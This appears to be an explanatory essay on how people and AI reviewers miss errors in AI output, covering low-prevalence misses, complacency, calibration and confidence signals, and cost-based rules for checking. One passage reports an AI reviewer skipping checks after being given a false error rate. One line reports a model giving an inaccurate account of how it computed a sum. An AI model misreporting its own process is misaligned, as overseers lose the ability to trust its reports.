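People doing a visual search are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

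People, including experts, miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12% (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

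*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change.

A higher threshold for reporting a target can be reasonable. Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the other images. In 1,000 images with ten targets, that makes about one miss and 69 false alarms. If the searcher raises the threshold until 30% of targets are missed, but is just as able to tell targets from other images, the false alarm rate falls to under 1%. That makes three misses and about eight false alarms. The total falls from 70 mistakes to 11, but missing a cancer does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

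Professional searchers did not reliably differ from novices in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. Telling people after every image whether they were right made the effect larger, probably because they kept hearing that they had been right to report nothing. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which may reflect publication bias, so the average effect may be too high.

The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more rare targets (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). This remedy also increased false alarms. Attention may play a part as well as the threshold. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind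 wandering*).

Reading an answer for errors differs from looking for a shape in an image because errors can take any form. But the Moses experiments suggest a similar effect, since people noticed more faulty questions when these were common.

Research on automation describes two related problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means that people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works. Shi and colleagues cite a 2010 review of this research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey for the point that people monitor a machine less well under a heavy workload, which is when they trust it most. Automation bias means that people follow a machine's recommendation over their own correct judgment, as the participants may have done with the insider-trading report.

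In an interview for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a regular AI user described complacency: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

### Hidden defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent, a model that edits and runs code by itself. Each person completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one that passed them despite a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

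One program had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example provided and a test with a canceled charge didn't reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund revealed it, because the balance should have been zero but wasn't.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. The other 43 attempts failed at different stages:

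| Where the attempt failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Extra checks were too general, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Extra checks tested for a different problem | 5 |
| A check exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants failed to fix 43 defects, and only six of those failures came from doing no extra checking. In more than half, they did check, but in a way that couldn't be expected to reveal the defect. For 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

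After the first round, participants saw how their programs had done. In the second round, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They did extra checks on just over 90% of these tasks, about as often as before. But they aimed more of the checks at a specific requirement and were better at recognizing what the check results meant. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since nobody did a second round without seeing how they had done in the first.

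Participants' caution seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent wrote one correct program in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is only weak evidence of complacency.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with coding agents made no clear difference. The rates also varied by defect, from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the refund task. Two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty, which is probably far more than in most real work, so given the low-prevalence effect, we would expect people to miss more errors outside the laboratory. But people may also take more care when a mistake has real consequences.

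### How much checking is worth it

Checking less as a model improves isn't necessarily a mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated how long a reviewer should check a draft to keep the total cost in time as low as possible. If the draft has an error with probability q, the best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R is the time it takes to fix one, and c is the time lost if it gets through. Below the error rate q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 10 hours, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The formula then gives:

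| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Errors caught | Drafts with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0 | 0.5% |

A better model saves this reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through until its error rate falls below 0.85%. The share of errors the reviewer catches drops from 92% to 15%, even though the reviewer isn't careless.

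This works only if the reviewer knows the error rate. Someone who believes it is 1% when it is really 10% will check for 50 seconds and let an error through in about 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as necessary.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. It could look up each figure, and its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. In the main test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave this rate correctly, no errors got through. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

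The reviewer was following the arithmetic in its instructions. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, while skipping the check at a 3% chance of losing 10 hours loses only 18 minutes on average. At the true rate of 30%, skipping it loses 180 minutes on average. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the errors got through only because it didn't look. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

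People don't usually have the costs written out for them, and participants in the other two experiments sometimes looked at the evidence and still missed the error. But a study of consultants that Lijo reanalyzed shows a similar pattern. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI averaged 38 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and an introduction to using it averaged 26 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. They may have trusted the model too much, or had little reason to check because nothing serious depended on the answer.

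### What a summary leaves out

Doctors can increasingly use language models to summarize patient records. Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries.

Even at the lowest of these rates, 1.47% of sentences, a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day with 30 sentences each would get about 440 made-up sentences a day. If the errors are spread at random, 36% of the summaries would contain at least one. A doctor checking each sentence would find nothing wrong in 98 or 99 out of 100, and people are most likely to miss errors when they are this rare.

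If the records behind these summaries each contain 100 relevant statements and the model leaves out 3.45% of them, the summaries are missing 3,450 statements a day. Many of these won't matter, but a missing allergy could.

Omissions are harder to see than false statements because there is nothing on the page to question. If a summary says that a patient had a blood transfusion, a doctor who doubts it can search the record. To find out what the summary left out, the doctor has to read the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A summary can be dangerously incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. The program that ignored refunds had the same kind of fault, since it handled the other charges correctly but left out a subtraction.

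A low rate of false statements can even result from leaving things out. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* (2024) had three models summarize intensive-care records and found four hallucinations from GPT-4 and none from ChatGPT or Llama 2. But ChatGPT and Llama 2 had also written fewer statements that could be false. Evaluators complained about missing details, including important treatments, so counting only hallucinations would have ranked the less useful summaries higher.

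Checking more carefully where a model tends to invent things may not help readers find omissions either. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), a study of 100 emergency visits, suggests that different types of error tend to occur in different parts of a summary. The average error had low potential for harm. Both studies used models that are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a reader still has to go back to the record to find an omission in a newer model's summary.

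### Fewer errors, caught less often

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on how much the model writes, how often it is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. Naito writes this as

undetected errors = V × p × (1 − d)

where V is now the number of answers, p is the error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an older model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. A newer one is wrong 1% of the time, but reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20%.

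| Per 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 40 (4%) | 8 (0.8%) |

The newer model is much safer overall, even when reviewers check its answers less well. If they stopped checking altogether, 1% of its answers would get through with an error, compared with the older model's 4%. So a fall in the share of errors caught isn't a good reason to go back to a less accurate model.

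But review now provides much less protection. An error by the older model had a 40% chance of getting through, compared with 80% for the newer model. Checking removes errors from 6% of the older model's answers and from only 0.2% of the newer one's. A hospital that relies on a doctor's review to stop a rare but fatal mistake can't assume the review works as well as it did when mistakes were common. Peer reviewers faced a similar task when a paper had two invented references among dozens of real ones.

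Reviewers' records can also mislead because, as Naito points out, institutions see only the errors that someone catches. In this example, caught errors fall by a factor of 30, but missed errors fall by only a factor of 5. If people also ask the newer model five times as many questions, 40 errors get through, as before, but reviewers report 10 instead of 60.

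## Showing users how sure the model is

A reader who knew which answers were likely to be wrong could check those and skip the rest. A model's probabilities contain some of this information, but ordinary chat output doesn't show it. Most people therefore judge an answer by its wording and by how earlier answers turned out.

In a 2004 review of research on trust in machines, John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little ignore it where it would help. Calibrated trust also varies with the task, so someone who has it relies heavily on a model for capital cities and much less for the page numbers of obscure articles. Someone who assumes every answer is 90% likely to be correct may be right on average, but will check too many capitals and too few page numbers.

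### Learning only from noticed errors

Experience is a poor guide to a system's accuracy if people miss most of its errors. Suppose a system makes a gross error in 2% of its answers and a small error in 8%, so it is 90% accurate. Users notice 80% of the gross errors and 15% of the small ones. The share of answers in which they notice an error is

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.016 + 0.012 = 2.8%

If users assume that everything else is right, the system looks 97.2% accurate to them. The table compares it with two other systems whose users are equally observant.

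| System | Gross errors | Small errors | Actual accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 2% | 8% | 90% | 97.2% |
| The same system without gross errors | 0 | 8% | 92% | 98.8% |
| A system with only gross errors | 5% | 0 | 95% | 96% |

The system with only gross errors is the most accurate, but it looks the worst. More experience doesn't correct this impression, because after a thousand answers, users of the first system will only be more confident in the 97.2% figure.

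Obvious errors may also reduce users' trust in a system more than their number justifies. In a 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid failed on targets they could easily find themselves trusted it less and disagreed with it more, even on difficult targets, than those whose aid failed only on difficult ones. They also performed worse overall.

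A person who fails at something easy will probably fail at something hard, but this is less true of language models. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may still translate a page well. As newer models make fewer mistakes on easy tasks, people lose the warning signs that used to make them careful.

### How to measure calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and average the differences:

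ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A model can have a low ECE without helping anyone find the errors, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. A second measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), shows how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the example has an AUC of only 0.59 because 12 of its 26 wrong answers have the higher of its two confidence figures.

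### What people thought the models knew

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses both measures to compare models' confidence with people's. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025, according to the lead author's university, UC Irvine (2025).

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

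They then recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 questions with the model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's own probability. In the table, "matched wording" means that the explanation expressed about as much doubt as the model's probabilities did.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
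| ECE of the model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE of people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE of people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC of the model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People given ordinary explanations were not much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were mostly too confident on the exam questions. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

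Part of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a wide spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those used in the experiment, so anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have been too confident. The choice of questions can't explain much of the result for PaLM 2, which was about 50% accurate on both the full set and the selection. Nor does it explain the low AUC, since a wide spread of confidence should, if anything, make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

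### Longer explanations and honest wording

Of the 301 participants, 179 saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at judging them (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). This comparison tests the effect of length directly, which Oliveira and colleagues' study did not do.

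People were least confident in the model's answers after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings in which the two matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" counted as a match for confidence of up to 65%, and "sure" for confidence above 75%. In these ratings, the gap in AUC between people and models was between a third and two-thirds smaller.

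This result comes from a simulation, since nobody used a system whose wording always matched the model's confidence. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than 0.59.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it ended by naming a different, incorrect option.

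Matched wording improved people's estimates but not their own answers to the exam questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Few of them knew the subjects well enough to correct the model. A sign of doubt is more useful to someone who knows enough to correct the answer or can look it up.

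Ordinary phrases are also a rough scale. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the words that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". A developer would be unlikely to guess that changing "pretty sure" to "quite sure" raises reliance by 40 percentage points. A percentage avoids this problem, but only if the model can produce an accurate one.

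### Three sources of confidence

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. They work well as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is one letter. In free text, a token can have a low probability because the model is unsure of the fact or because there are many good ways to phrase it. And once a reasoning model has written out its reasoning and reached "1872", it gives that year a very high probability as its final answer, even if the reasoning was shaky.

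Agreement between repeated answers gets around some of this. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a widely used version, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. In its simplest form, a program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. It then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose a model answers a question about one treaty ten times and always gives 1871, but in five different wordings, twice each. Counting every wording separately, the entropy is 2.32, which suggests a lot of doubt. Counting meanings, it is zero. For another treaty, the model always uses the same wording but gives 1871 six times, 1872 three times and 1870 once. The entropy is then 1.30 either way. Only the count by meaning shows that the model is less sure of the second date.

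Asking the model ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking once. It also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, for example because it learned a misprint. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that abstains when two answers disagree, which takes less computation but also misses these repeated errors.

The third source is the model's own stated confidence. Any chatbot can be asked for a figure, but it writes "80%" as it writes everything else, one token at a time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method it hadn't used. A stated confidence could likewise be a plausible number with little connection to the model's probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence is less accurate than token probabilities, but also a study in which careful prompting produced well-calibrated figures for short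 answers.

None of these sources separates right answers from wrong ones very well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an average AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That is close to the figures Steyvers and colleagues found for token probabilities, though the questions and models differed. A developer can use such a signal to withhold doubtful answers, but this also discards correct ones. In the paper's illustration, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the correct answers, even with well-calibrated confidence. Out of 1,000 answers, at least 375 of the 750 right ones would be lost to remove about 230 of the 250 wrong ones. Showing the doubt next to the answer avoids this loss but leaves the user to decide what to do.

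### Training a model to know how sure it is

GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that when training rewards right answers, a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence with each answer, then subtracted from the reward the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

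A model does best under this rule by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 40%, stating 40% gives an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models' calibration worse, while training with the penalty improved it without lowering their accuracy. Like the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend, this rule penalizes unjustified confidence.

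So post-training can damage calibration or improve it, depending on what it rewards. It doesn't always make models overconfident, as GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions. But in early 2026, the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment still guessed too often when errors carried heavy penalties. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, from May 2026, also reports that most leading models seldom decline to answer and have high hallucination rates as a result.

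### Highlighting doubtful code and figures

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer could help people find its errors. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given the lowest probabilities, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to change.

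| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens didn't help. Many of these tokens were correct and had low probability only because the model had several good choices, as with the word that starts a function or the name of a new variable. Highlights based on other programmers' edits pointed to real mistakes and saved time. The study had only 30 participants, so the differences in tests passed could be due to chance, even though they look large.

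The successful highlights had an unrealistic advantage because up to six people had already corrected the same code. A tool for new code would have to predict such edits, and its highlights would probably be less accurate. Highlighting one part of the code can also lead users to think the rest is correct. In one task, the only highlight was on an extra zero. Deleting it made the program pass every test, but the program still failed in one rare case that the tests didn't cover.

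Color-coding worked better in a search tool. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose the vehicle with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either a normal search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5. The last question included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task called for the cargo space with the rear seats down, but the model tended to give the space with the seats up, which was a real figure for the right car and in the right unit. People relied too much on the tool when it made mistakes.

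In a second experiment, some participants saw possibly incorrect information marked in color. They noticed errors substantially more often and made better decisions, but most other measures barely changed. A figure for cargo space is easier to mark and check than a token of code because it is a single claim that another search can test.

Users may still misread what a confidence score means. In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) showed nine people mock-ups of a chatbot with such scores. Several found a colored label easy to understand, but one assumed that it combined the number of sources, their quality and the number of uncertain passages.

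### First-person doubt, disclaimers and web search

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more accurately. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. All participants could consult other sources, but Yazan and colleagues point out that people with the AI did so less and were less accurate overall than people without it.

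A general disclaimer had less effect. In an online experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice didn't significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had seen such information, but excluding them didn't change the result.

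A search button next to the chatbot didn't solve the problem either. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its wrong answers were near misses. For example, it named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person, although French Guiana is a territory of France. A browser extension recorded that 82 participants consulted ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never consulted any.

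Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked its answer. They checked according to habit and their general trust in chatbots. But they visited ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones.

The number of ordinary websites participants visited didn't predict their accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and some participants stopped searching after finding one page that agreed with the chatbot. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but their advantage wasn't larger on the questions where they used those tools most, so it may reflect the kind of person who consults them. Everyone had access to web search, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have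 done without it.

### Why the results conflict

These interfaces differed in how well they helped people locate errors. Color-coding in search and highlights based on edits both marked which part of an answer to doubt. Highlights on low-probability tokens also marked specific places, but often the wrong ones. The German disclaimer applied equally to every sentence, so it couldn't help anyone find an error. Neither the search button nor the health chatbot's optional verification button indicated when to use it.

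The experiments also measured success differently. All the German chatbot's answers were true, so rating them less credible would have been a mistake. The one-sentence warning next to GPT-3.5's fabrications did help people, but two-thirds of the answers in that experiment were false. A general warning is more useful when errors are common. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the warning would be a false alarm 19 times out of 20, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

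Whether users can act on their doubt also matters. Steyvers and colleagues' participants estimated accuracy better but had no way to find the right answer, whereas users of the vehicle search tool could search again. The best evidence therefore supports signals that apply to a particular claim, match actual errors reasonably well and come with an easy way to check the claim. No experiment here tests all three features together with a current model, and most of the models tested were much weaker than today's. People's responses to length and wording may change more slowly than the models do.

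### Ordinary ways of judging a source

Without such signals, people judge a chatbot's answers by the methods they use for other sources. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus examines five of these methods and argues that none works properly for chatbots.

- **Authority:** a reference book or an expert has a reputation to rely on. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models what people write and not the world they write about.
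- **Style:** expert-sounding prose is a fair sign of knowledge in people, but not in chatbots.
- **Content:** readers can reject an absurd claim. They can't accept a plausible one on that basis, because a chatbot may state a guess in the same way as a fact.
- **Testing on known facts:** if a source is right about what readers already know, they trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", in a different sense from the one above.
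- **Comparing sources:** several independent sources may confirm a claim, but asking one chatbot repeatedly, or several similar ones, adds little.

Magnus tested ChatGPT on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that only a handful of philosophy papers use. When asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. But when it was first asked about a related, much-discussed argument, it often explained that argument well and then described the thesis wrongly. A reader who tested it on the familiar argument would have trusted it more just before it started making things up. Once, it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone could reject because two of the surnames don't match. A wrong description of the thesis would have seemed plausible if it had come with the right three surnames.

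The arguments about style and known facts fit the evidence well. The objection to comparing answers is too strong, since semantic entropy's AUC of 0.79 shows that disagreement between a model's own answers is a useful but imperfect sign of error. A chatbot's probabilities also partly distinguish guesses from facts, even if its prose may not. Magnus wrote about chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, before they routinely searched the web. When a chatbot links to a page, readers can judge that source in the usual ways if they open it.

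Magnus also doubts that an overall error rate would help, because accuracy depends on the model, the topic and the wording of the question. That is a good reason to decide separately for each answer whether to check it.

### When checking is worth it

Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, c the cost of using a wrong answer, d the chance that a check finds the error, and k the cost of the check. Someone who doesn't check loses q × c on average. Someone who does check pays k and still loses q × (1 − d) × c, because some errors get through. Checking costs less when

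k + q × (1 − d) × c < q × c

which simplifies to

q × c × d > k

The rule is to check when the chance of an error, times its cost, times the chance of finding it, is greater than the cost of checking. It assumes that correcting an error takes no extra time. Lijo's formula deals with how long to check, while this one deals with whether a particular check is worth doing. Here are some made-up cases:

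| What to check | q | c | d | Average saving | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A café's opening hours | 3% | 20 minutes | 95% | 34 seconds | 1 minute |
| Whether a cited article exists | 1% | 2 hours | 95% | 68 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Whether the article supports a claim | 10% | 2 hours | 80% | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The same for a court filing | 10% | 100 hours | 80% | 8 hours | 15 minutes |
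| A drug dose | 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 95% | 57 minutes | 3 minutes |

The drug dose is the least likely to be wrong but is well worth checking. It isn't worth spending a minute to check the café's hours, even though they are 30 times as likely to be wrong as the dose.

People easily forget that a check can miss an error. Rereading a fluent answer may catch only 2% of the claims that go beyond their source, even though it feels like checking. At that rate, in the example of the cited article, where an error would waste two hours, the average time saved by checking falls from about 10 minutes to 14 seconds. Asking the same model "Are you sure?" has a similar weakness if the model tends to repeat its errors.

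The rule also shows how much a good confidence signal can help. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, an undetected error wastes two hours, and a six-minute check finds 90% of errors. Checking an answer saves 5.4 minutes on average, less than the check takes, so it isn't worth doing and every error gets through. Now suppose the interface flags a fifth of the answers, and 17% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Checking then saves an average of 18 minutes for a flagged answer and two minutes for any other. A user who checks only the flagged answers catches 61% of all errors.

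To use the rule, people need a realistic value for q, and they will set it too low if they count only the errors they happen to notice. Users of the system that looked 97.2% accurate would put q at 2.8%. If an error again wastes two hours and a check takes six minutes, they would expect checking to save three minutes and decide not to check. The true value of q is 10%, and checking would save almost 11 minutes. Users can get a better estimate by checking a random sample of answers against sources, including answers that look fine. In a sample of 100, they would find about nine errors, instead of the three they would normally notice.
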